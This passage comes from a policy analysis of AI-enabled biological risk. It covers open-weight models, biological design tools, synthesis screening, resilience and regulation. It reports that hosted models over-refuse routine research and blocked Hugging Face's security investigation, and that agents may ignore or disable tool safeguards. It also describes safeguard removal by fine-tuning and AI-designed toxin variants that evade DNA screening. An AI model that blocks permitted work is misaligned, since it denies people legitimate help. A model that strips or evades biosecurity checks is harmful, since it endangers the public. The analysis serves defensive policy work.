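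An outside reviewer might have asked for that check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for external review of Risk Reports, and since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request a review. According to The Next Web, the trust had not requested one when the August report appeared.

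## Open-weight models and specialised biological AI tools

When Anthropic discovered that its biological classifiers had not covered its contractors' platforms, it could search eleven months of messages for signs of misuse because the models ran on servers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot search for misuse this way, because it never sees the conversations people have with downloaded copies. It also cannot add safeguards to those copies.

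General frameworks work best for large language models that run on their developers' own servers. They tend to assume that dangerous models are large and general-purpose, that the developer controls who uses them, and that a harmful request can be recognised from its wording.

| Assumption | Hosted language model | Open-weight language model | Biological AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models are large and general | Holds | Mostly holds | Fails, because many tools are small and narrow |
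| The developer controls access | Mostly holds | Fails once the parameters are public | Fails for the many tools that are open |
| Wording reveals a harmful request | Holds in part | Holds in part, but the developer never sees the request | Fails, because most tools take biological data instead of written requests |

Even for hosted models, the wording of a request is an unreliable guide to its risk. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) covers 16 combinations of a language model and agent software. The models missed many hidden hazards but also refused a significant share of routine research tasks. They responded to the wording of a request rather than the underlying biology, so an alarming word could block harmless work, and the absence of such words was weak evidence that a task was safe.

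### How far open-weight models are behind

In 2026 RAND tested several open-weight language models for biosecurity risks. Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview with RAND that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, the most advanced available. Her team also found that many capable actors could remove the models' safeguards easily and cheaply. She named neither the models nor the tests, so it is hard to tell how close the capabilities were. She also cautioned that getting information out of a model is one small step in the long process of carrying out an attack, and that nobody has a good way to test the whole process.

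According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by a few months in tests of cyber and biology skills. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. This is only limited evidence of weak safeguards, because dual-use tasks also have legitimate purposes and a model that refused them all would be of little use to biologists.

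*BioTIER* (2026) provides a better test of refusals by grading biology prompts from benign to catastrophic, which separates the requests a model should decline from those it should answer. According to *BioTIER*, most earlier benchmarks do not separate catastrophic risks from dual-use research and harmless knowledge, so a model's refusal rate on those benchmarks does not show whether it declines the right requests.

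OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High capability in biology, a rating that comes with safeguards. If open-weight models reach similar ability a few months later, those safeguards only delay general access to that level of help by a few months. Governments and companies can use the delay to strengthen other defences, but a developer of a hosted model should not count on its safeguards to contain a capability permanently.

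### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can still control what it publishes. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. Its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology, let it browse the web, and compared it with other open and hosted models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold.

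OpenAI tested the right model, because an attacker can remove the refusals that an ordinary safety evaluation of an open-weight model measures. Its test measured what the model could do without them. The comparison with o3 is also informative, because novices in the 2025 laboratory trial could use o3 and gained little measurable advantage on the core tasks. They would presumably have gained little from a weaker model too. However, OpenAI did not have that result when it released gpt-oss, and the trial provides much less evidence about skilled users.

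The "worst case" was also limited to what OpenAI's staff could produce at the time. People who download the model can apply better training methods years later, or connect it to software that did not exist when OpenAI tested it. If a repeat assessment finds a higher risk, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model can do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

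Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation practices suited to open weights and looked for them in 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices they checked, and most met none. This finding is about how the models were evaluated and does not show that the other 36 families are dangerous.

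### Filtering what a language model learns

Developers of open-weight models need safeguards that still work after the weights are released. Filtering hazardous biological information out of the training data is more promising than refusal training, because anyone who wants the missing knowledge has to add it back to the model.

The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* describes this research as promising but early and small in scale. A result from a small model may not carry over to a much larger one, which can infer more from the harmless material that is left. Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies later or that an agent finds online. Unfiltered models that have already been released remain in circulation.

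Guerra said that tamper-resistant safeguards would be ideal, but that it is unclear whether developers will ever achieve them. Filtering is still worthwhile because it makes misuse slower and harder. A developer could reasonably rely on it against a novice, but much less against a well-funded team.

### The case for openness

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the companies accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness makes advanced AI more accessible, lets outsiders find and fix weaknesses, and gives defenders tools as good as the attackers'.

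The attack on Hugging Face that summer gave some support to the argument about defenders. The company wanted to use AI to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done to its servers, but the safeguards on advanced hosted models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A hosted model's biology filters could similarly block a public health laboratory studying an unfamiliar outbreak, and the laboratory could have particular trouble in a country the developer does not serve.

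The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* makes the bolder argument that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the biological harms even if those harms are large. This position is coherent for someone who thinks openness reduces other serious dangers from AI. But the benefits and harms fall on different people, and those who would die in an epidemic have not agreed to the trade-off.

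Developers more often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing open or hosted models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this standard because its baseline keeps shifting and because OpenAI applied it without external oversight. The article also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

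Comparing an open-weight model with hosted models on capability alone can understate the risk of releasing it, because safeguards on hosted models also limit misuse. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a hosted model, and its safeguards stop 80 of them. Releasing an equally capable open-weight model raises the number who can get help from 20 to 100, even though the best capability available stays the same. A developer should therefore compare an open release mainly with other open-weight models, which are just as easy to modify and just as permanent. If an equally capable one is already public, there is a strong argument that the new release adds little risk.

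*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed. For biology, a developer could first give vetted researchers access to the parameters, and publish them only if the researchers found nothing alarming. This would catch some mistakes while they could still be corrected, but publication would remain irreversible.

### Biological AI tools

Language models are useful to an attacker mainly as advisers, while biological AI tools do a narrower job. Some make predictions, such as the shape of a protein from its sequence or the effect of a mutation. Others generate new proteins, genes or whole genomes with properties the user wants. Chan and colleagues recount that during the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models to predict which variants of the virus would spread well or escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

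In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra divides AI's biological risks into three kinds: helping people acquire a weapon, helping them evade biosecurity controls, and enabling weapons that do not exist in nature. Language models are most relevant to the first and biological tools to the last, so the tools mostly matter for skilled actors.

Even a small biological AI tool can pose a risk, because it is trained on specialised data for a single task and needs neither general knowledge nor fluent English. Chan and colleagues cite a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed within hours to propose tens of thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical agents. Making such molecules is much harder than proposing them, but the example shows that a medical tool can be put to harmful use with little change.

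Rules based on size or computing power can miss a dangerous tool. To account for this, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set the computing-power threshold for reporting models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Many academic tools would still have fallen below that lower threshold.

Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies already restrict access to many of their tools and data because they are proprietary. She was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes. Academic scientists publish their models so that others can check and build on the work, and a small team may have nobody responsible for considering misuse.

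### Why refusal training does not carry over

Chan and colleagues point out that techniques for aligning language models, such as refusal training, transfer poorly to biological models. The user of a protein design tool typically enters a sequence or structure and receives another one without stating a purpose, so there is no request on which to base a refusal.

The output of specialised biological tools is also difficult to judge. A reviewer who knows biology can often tell what a language model's answer is for by reading it, but a new protein sequence may require laboratory work before anyone knows what it does. Developers who tried to train a tool on examples of dangerous designs would first have to collect those designs, which would itself be hazardous.

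The dual-use problem would remain even if a tool could identify dangerous outputs. Removing its ability to predict that a viral variant will escape immunity would also deprive vaccine developers of a warning.

### The global risk index

The most systematic survey of these tools is the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. It identified 1,107 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 state-of-the-art ones in detail, scoring how much each tool's capabilities could help with misuse and recording how openly the tool was available.

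Thirteen of the 57 tools (23%) were in the highest risk category. Eight of those 13 were fully open, and 82.5% of all 57 had at least one open component. Chan and colleagues report that the researchers found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility.

How dangerous a tool was did not correlate with how easy it was to get, so developers seem to have decided what to publish mostly on grounds other than risk, such as the habits of their field or the rules of a journal. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found safeguards on only 3%.

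The researchers chose the most advanced tools for assessment, so the 23% share of dangerous tools does not apply to all 1,107. The index also describes a fast-growing field at a single point in time. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The scores are based on expert judgement about what a tool could contribute, since nobody has observed an attacker using one.

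The small number is encouraging for risk managers because controls on 13 tools, or even several times that many, would leave the great majority of biological AI open. But eight of the 13 are already public, which makes them harder to control.

### Evo 2 and AI-designed viruses

Evo 2, a genomic language model, is the best-known biological tool with a safeguard built into its training. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life, and it can predict the effects of mutations and generate long DNA sequences. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. They then published the model with open weights.

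*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that further training could partly restore the ability removed by excluding data. It concludes that the filtering does not withstand tampering under some circumstances, and that the original model may have picked up some relevant ability despite the filtering. The recovered ability was modest, and the study tested only Evo 2 and did not establish how it would perform on other families of viruses. GovAI seems right that filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them when the missing data are public. GovAI adds that AI coding assistants are reducing the skill needed to modify such a model, so the delay is getting shorter.

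The exclusion did not cover phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers used Evo and its successor to generate complete phage genomes based on one small, well-studied virus, and 16 of them worked in laboratory tests. Chan and colleagues call this an important step from designing single components towards designing whole biological systems. Phages are harmless to people, and some doctors use them to treat antibiotic-resistant bacterial infections.

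The result shows that a model can generate a whole, functional viral genome, but not that it can design a virus dangerous to people. The researchers started from an existing virus, and a later analysis found that working designs stayed close to known sequences. A human pathogen would also need to infect people, spread between them and cause serious disease, which are separate problems. As of Chan and colleagues' review, nobody had published a new human pathogen designed by AI and validated in the laboratory. Such a result might go unpublished, but the reported weaknesses of genomic models make it more likely that the work is still difficult.

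### Controlling the data

If anyone can retrain an open model on public data, controls on the data might last longer than controls on the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that determine how a laboratory must handle a pathogen. Pathogen data would be sorted by how much they are expected to add to a model's dangerous capabilities. Restrictions would tighten at each level, but most biological data would stay open.

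The proposal has two advantages. It applies before anyone trains a model, so it covers small academic tools and open-weight models alike. It also concentrates on a small share of data, mostly measurements that connect a pathogen's genetic sequence to what the pathogen does. Producing these measurements takes slow, expensive laboratory work, so an attacker could not easily reproduce them. Guerra cites as a precedent human genome data, which scientists already obtain through controlled access that protects patients' privacy without stopping research.

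Data levels can do little about data that are already public, so they are mainly useful for data that scientists have yet to collect. Somebody must also assign each new dataset a level before it is clear what a future model could learn from it. During an outbreak, countries need to share information about a virus within days, and a review that took weeks could lead to deaths. An emergency exemption would avoid this delay but would release the most sensitive data when interest in them is greatest. Even so, data levels look like the best long-term measure for biological tools, because they restrict access to data, the one input that an attacker might be unable to replace.

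### Controlling who uses a tool

NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, by Carter. Carter interviewed more than 20 experts and arrived at two principles: access should depend on a tool's level of risk, and security should be balanced against equitable access. The framework covers how to rate a tool's risk, what makes users legitimate, and how to verify that they are.

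Under managed access, scientists would run a higher-risk tool through a hosting service instead of downloading it. This restores the control that open publication gives up, since the service could log unusual use and withdraw a tool that proved riskier than expected. Carter observes that managed access also protects other safeguards, because users without a copy of the model cannot remove them.

Academic scientists will have reasons to object to hosting a tool instead of publishing it. Hosting costs money every month, whereas publishing a file costs almost nothing, and a research grant may end long before people stop using the tool. Scientists also learn less from a model they can't inspect or adapt. To address these objections, Carter recommends that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the access rules, and that platforms let users find, compare and adapt tools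 while using transparent criteria to approve them.

Managed access suits new tools in the highest risk category but not ordinary ones, where the checks would mostly exclude students and scientists at little-known institutions. It could cover future versions of the eight open tools in the index, but not the versions already released.

### Assessing a tool before training

The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. Carter asks the same of biological tool developers and proposes that they apply a tiered risk framework during development. Forecasting is more practical for these tools than for language models, because a company training a general model may not know which abilities will improve, while a team training a biological tool has chosen its data and knows what it wants the tool to predict. The team can therefore ask at the outset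 whether a malicious user would want the same predictions.

An early assessment also identifies the problem while changes are still easy to make. The team could leave out some data, plan for managed access, or publish its findings without the parameters, none of which would help once the parameters were public.

The main weakness is that the team would be judging its own project. An institutional committee that reviews dual-use research could take over the difficult cases, but few of its members may understand machine learning, and US rules have encouraged but not required such reviews of computational work. Funders have more leverage because they decide before the work starts. They could require a short assessment with every application, and a full one only when the answers raised concern. Assessors would also have to consider the tool's maturity, since software that works only for its developers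 presents less risk than a polished product.

### Language models that operate biological tools

Biological tools were once hard to use, which served as an accidental safeguard. A user had to choose the right tool, prepare the data, run commands and interpret the output. Language-model agents can increasingly do this work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from July 2026, argues that combining agents with these tools may create capabilities that neither technology shows when tested alone. Agents could let less skilled people use existing tools and help skilled people combine several tools for more advanced work than they could manage themselves.

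In a study for RAND, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested the early steps of using biological tools. They asked agents based on seven language models to choose suitable tools for various tasks, then carry out simple exercises with two of the tools. Many models scored around 80% when a question described only the function needed, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what was required.

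With the two tools, most agents could complete the exercises, but not every time. They often failed because they mishandled data, and giving them more biological information did not reliably help. The result is modest, and the exercises were far from a weapons project. However, mishandling data is a software problem, and language models have been improving quickly at software, so a risk manager should expect these failures to become rarer.

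The hosted models frequently declined tasks that involved some risk, either by refusing or because a filter stopped them. A biological tool on its own receives only data, but a person who uses it through a hosted agent has to describe the task in words, and the agent's developer can see the request and the steps that follow. Developers of hosted agents can therefore apply safeguards to tools that have none. Someone who uses an open-weight agent avoids that check, so using one with an open biological tool involves the fewest controls.

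The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers test agents and tools together, and check whether an agent can rebuild a capability that a toolmaker deliberately left out. It also recommends monitoring the agent's use of software and data, because warning signs may be spread over many steps and not appear in any single answer. It reports that safeguards built into individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, since agents may ignore or disable them. For higher-risk work, it suggests restricted access, extra authorisation and human review.

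These recommendations are sensible but contain no thresholds or deadlines. The Forum represents companies that sell agents, and its conclusion that no single party can manage the risk also spreads the responsibility. The agent's developer is best placed to run the combined tests. A university team cannot reasonably test a new protein model with every agent on the market, but an AI company could test each new agent with the 13 highest-risk tools in the index.

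### Automated laboratories

An agent that operates design software produces only a file, but automated laboratories, where robots carry out the experiments, can turn some of those files into physical results. These laboratories matter for risk assessment because the best evidence against large uplift for novices comes from a trial in which people did everything by hand.

In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 worked with Ginkgo's automated laboratory to make a harmless protein more cheaply. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40%. A person testing 100 mixtures a day would have needed about a year to test that many.

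The experiment was unusually well suited to automation because it had a clear goal and a result that machines could measure. It covered one protein and one production method, and people still prepared materials and oversaw the work. It is therefore good evidence that a language model can direct a long series of experiments, but weak evidence that it could manage a project with a hard-to-measure goal and equipment that keeps failing.

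Other systems have automated the kind of work that gave novices trouble. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, in which language-model agents and a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people do by hand, and CRISPR-GPT, an agent system that guided junior researchers through successful gene-editing experiments. The robot replaced the user's manual skill, and CRISPR-GPT made up for limited experience. An assessor who records tacit knowledge as a barrier should therefore check whether the actor has access to such a system and, if so, revise the profile.

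Few people have an advanced automated laboratory, because one is expensive and a lone novice could not build it. States and wealthy groups could, but they can also hire scientists, so they would gain mostly speed and secrecy. Cloud laboratories would make a larger difference, because they run experiments for remote customers, who can rent equipment they could never afford to buy. Those customers have to send their instructions to the company that owns the robots, and its staff can ask who they are and refuse the job.

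## Protections outside the AI developer, and who must provide them

A cloud laboratory that refuses a suspicious job, a DNA supplier that turns away a customer, or a hospital that recognises an unusual infection early may stop an attack that no AI developer noticed. General AI frameworks offer these organisations little, because they focus on how each company should manage the risks of its own systems. But the risk of a biological attack also depends on suppliers, laboratories, health agencies and governments, and on whether they share what they notice with each other.

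### RAND's nine mitigations

In August, RAND (2026) published a "defense-in-depth" strategy, in which an attacker who gets past one protection still faces others. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the strategy covers only events roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and focuses on preventing a release. Steph Guerra, the lead author, said on RAND's podcast that such events have precedents. COVID-19 caused about seven million confirmed deaths, and the 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people.

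This scope leaves out attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001 and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the event the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels about. The best strategy against the largest attacks may therefore not be the best one against smaller, more likely ones.

The researchers considered six types of attacker, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biology nearly match America's. They asked what each could do at every step before an attack, and where a protection would get in the way. The nine mitigations fall into four lines of defence:

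| Line of defence | Number of mitigations | What they involve | Attackers they suit best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing access to information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for models, including open ones, and managed access to sensitive systems | People with little expertise or money |
| Controlling materials | 1 | Wider screening of products that could go into a weapon, and of the customers who order them | People with little expertise or money |
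| Detecting misuse | 2 | Monitoring AI use in real time, and sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments | Actors able to work around restrictions |
| Deterring attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | States and well-funded groups |

The last column is a matter of degree. ScholarPeer describes a trade-off in which ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while states are hard to block but easier to deter. Other countries can punish a state through its territory, officials and economy. A small group may have none of these, or may not care about punishment. Fear of discovery can still affect such a group, at least for a time, as it did when Aum Shinrikyo expected a police raid.

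Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, deters attackers only if they expect it to work. CGSR (2026), a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that an attacker would be widely expected to use biological agents covertly. This makes timely detection and attribution central to deterrence. The summary adds that the necessary technologies are now largely available, but that nobody has combined them into one system of defence.

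The record of tracing biological attacks is discouraging. The FBI took almost seven years to identify its suspect in the anthrax letters case, a scientist at an American army laboratory. The National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. A government planning a covert attack might reasonably expect investigators to take years and its denials to divide other countries.

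Governments also cannot put the whole strategy in place quickly. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest defences would take more than four years to build, and RAND found that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, which suggests there is still time to start. But AI developers release several generations of models in four years, so models could cross thresholds that seem distant now before the slowest defences are ready.

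Some of the work needs no new technology. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) is a useful check on RAND's list because it starts from what could realistically be done. It includes better disease surveillance and attribution, as RAND's list does, and adds enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment. Governments could begin with that enforcement while the slower projects are under way.

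### Why companies need to pool warning signs

An attacker might consult several AI models and buy supplies from several vendors. According to RAND's key takeaways, reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, each company would see only an ambiguous signal, while someone who saw all the signals together might recognise a pattern. AI developers have already faced this problem. The operator of a reseller platform used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, so no single developer could see the whole project.

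A hypothetical example shows how much companies could gain by pooling warning signs. Suppose one customer in a million is planning an attack, and an AI developer, a DNA supplier and an equipment vendor each watch for a mild warning sign. Each sign appears in half of attackers and 1% of innocent customers. A customer who shows one sign has about a one in 20,000 chance of being an attacker, which is far too low for a company to act on. If the signs are independent, a customer who shows all three has a one in nine chance of being one.

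In practice, the signs would be correlated. A virologist asks an AI model about viruses, orders viral DNA and buys equipment for growing viruses, all for the same legitimate project. If an innocent customer who shows one sign has a 30% chance of showing each of the others, the chance that a customer with all three is an attacker falls to about one in 7,200. To avoid flagging mostly legitimate virologists, a pooled system would also need reassuring information, such as a university committee's approval of the project.

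Companies also have reasons not to share information. Showing that an account at one company and an order at another belong to the same person requires personal data. Customers may sue over a false accusation, and an order can reveal a drug company's commercial plans. RAND acknowledges that its strategy needs legal clarification and a central system that no single organisation can provide.

Banking offers a precedent for reporting suspicious biological orders and requests. American banks must report suspicious transactions to a unit of the Treasury, which can compare reports from different banks. The law protects banks from lawsuits over these reports and forbids them to warn the customer. But banks file millions of reports a year, and most concern nothing serious. A biological system could have the same problem, so it should start with the few kinds of orders and requests that matter most.

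AI developers could also give other organisations information and tools, and the Frontier Model Forum includes this kind of help in its taxonomy. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions* suggests screening metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis, which could be one use for such information. A DNA supplier could then consider how a customer arrived at a design as well as the design itself. This information would be most informative when it comes from hosted tools that keep reliable records.

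### How synthesis screening works

A digital design usually becomes a physical object when its DNA is synthesized, so screening by the DNA supplier can work regardless of which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all. Screening also has to allow medical uses. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) notes that commercial DNA synthesis has allowed patients to drive their own cancers into remission.

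The supplier's software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from pathogens and toxins of concern. If it finds a close match, a specialist decides whether the match matters, because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. Staff also check who the customer is and whether the order fits their work. They can ask for an explanation, refuse the order or contact the authorities.

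Marcus Graf, a biosecurity expert quoted by Big Think, considers it a good sign when a supplier's customer is a known scientific organisation. Relying on this sign favours established institutions, as vetted access to AI models does. It also does little to stop misuse by insiders, who order through an institution the supplier already trusts.

Each check compensates for some of the other's weaknesses. Customer screening can flag a buyer with no scientific affiliation even if the software finds no match, and sequence screening can flag a dangerous order even if the customer is a professor. But the software can compare an order only with what its makers thought to include. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that static lists will be insufficient once new organisms are relatively easy to design. It says that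 designing them this easily is considerably beyond today's most advanced AI systems, though perhaps closer than it seems.

### The Microsoft study of AI-designed proteins

A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with different sequences can have similar shapes. As a result, AI design software can already propose a variant of a toxin that might still work but whose sequence differs too much from the original for screening software to recognise.

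*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested four screening tools of the kind that DNA suppliers use. The team, led by Microsoft scientists, used open-source design software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. The tools recognised the original proteins well but did not reliably catch the variants.

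The team worked with the makers of the screening tools on software updates before publishing the result. The updated tools caught an average of about 97% of the variants that the team considered most likely to keep the original protein's function.

The 3% is not an attacker's chance of success, because the team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would function. An attacker would also have to pass the supplier's other checks and turn the protein into a weapon. However, the 97% applies to variants of known proteins designed with the software of that time, so it may not hold for later design software. If a harmful protein had a function unlike any in the database, the screening software would have no original to compare it with.

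The Washington Times (2025) reported that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, was not convinced the fix would be enough. He and his colleagues asked whether it is easier to design a new harmful function with AI or to detect one with AI. The study cannot answer that question, but it shows that suppliers can respond to a known weakness. They will need to keep doing so, as antivirus makers do. A law that prescribed one method of comparing sequences would soon be out of date, so it would be better to require regular tests of whether suppliers catch the sequences they should.

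### Whether suppliers have to screen

Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA voluntarily screen orders through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009. Screening costs them money and sometimes loses them customers. Because it is voluntary, competitors can gain an advantage by skipping it, which lets them charge less and deliver sooner.

In the United States, the White House tried to encourage screening through research funding. Its 2024 framework told federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump's order on biological research gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the deadline passed without a new version. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the existing frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but are not binding across the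 industry.

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026, would close much of that gap by having the Commerce Department write binding screening rules for suppliers. The bill does not appear to have become law, so American suppliers have no general legal duty to screen.

The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have a general screening duty in force yet.

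The Forecasting Research Institute's experts assumed mandatory screening when they estimated that safeguards could remove most of the added risk from AI. A developer that cites their estimate to show that its model's residual risk is acceptable is therefore relying on a screening requirement that does not yet exist.

### Prevention or resilience

Preventive measures depend on someone recognising a dangerous person, request or sequence in time. Advocates of resilience expect that one will eventually be missed, so they would put more effort into limiting the damage from an outbreak by detecting it early, developing vaccines and treatments quickly, and stockpiling protective equipment.

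Design tools give this argument some force. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) notes that these tools can help engineer molecules that never existed in nature. Nobody can list such a molecule in advance, but a good respirator filters airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified what they carry.

War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* reaches a similar conclusion for almost the opposite reason. Its author, who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering, argues that AI can help moderately skilled people change existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from scratch. The near-term threat therefore resembles natural pandemics, and defence depends mainly on being able to counter pandemics of known viruses.

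The two arguments support different purchases. If the main danger is a modified version of a known virus, governments should prepare vaccines and drugs for known virus families. If it is something nobody has seen before, they should buy equipment that works against almost anything. According to another article in War on the Rocks, adversaries can now design threats that evade surveillance built for natural pathogens and resist stockpiled treatments. That weakens the case for relying on particular drugs much more than the case for respirators and clean indoor air.

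A more general objection to relying on resilience is that it may be too slow. The first COVID-19 vaccines received emergency approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Since 2021, the G7 has backed a plan to cut that to 100 days for a future pandemic, but a fast outbreak could still do a lot of harm in that time. If 100 people are infected at the start and infections double every five days, the total reaches about 105 million after 100 days. This calculation ignores immunity and changes in people's behaviour, both of which would slow the spread.

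Detecting the same outbreak 20 days earlier would leave about 6.5 million infections when the vaccine arrived, if the 100 days began at detection. Protective equipment and cleaner air could help even more. If they lengthened the doubling time from five days to ten, the total after 100 days would be about 100,000. The most valuable parts of resilience are therefore those that work before there is a vaccine.

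These protections are expensive and take time to build. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) observe that physical defences do not improve as fast as computer hardware, while AI assistance and design tools might. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises an earlier RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, which concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. Equipment also wears out or expires, and governments have to keep paying for it even in years when nothing happens.

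Unlike prevention, resilience also helps against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so its value does not depend on estimates of AI risk that differ 200-fold between forecasters. It can also deter some attackers, as the title *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) suggests. A state has less reason to start an epidemic if it expects its enemy to contain it, but an attacker who would be satisfied with a few hundred deaths may not be deterred.

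Prevention deserves priority against novices, since refusing them information or materials is much cheaper than containing an epidemic. Resilience matters most against states, insiders and anyone else preventive measures are likely to miss. Governments need both, but the case for respirators, clean air and early detection is especially strong because they are useful even if the threat profiles are wrong.

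### What the law requires of AI developers

Several governments now have laws or frameworks that cover biological misuse of AI. Most of the binding duties fall on the developers of the largest models.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU | Model evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and security | Binding, with enforcement since August 2026 |
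| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework, reports on new models and incident reports | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Broadly similar duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Recommended measures against a list of risks, including weapons knowledge | Guidance |
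| White House accord | Six technology companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The accompanying code of practice names CBRN misuse as one of four risks that developers must always assess. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

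SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. The dispute over baselines is therefore also a legal one, because a developer may argue that its model only repeated what was online.

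California requires each large developer to write and follow its own framework, but does not set the level of capability at which a model must be restricted. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to ignore its own threshold, but not to raise it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be subject to all of the law's requirements.

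New York's law resembles California's but requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Companies operating nationwide also have to consider other state measures, such as Illinois's SB 315.

China's framework comes from a national standards committee. In the second version, published in September 2025, the committee added the risk of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework does not itself impose penalties, though Chinese authorities can use such guidance when they write binding rules.

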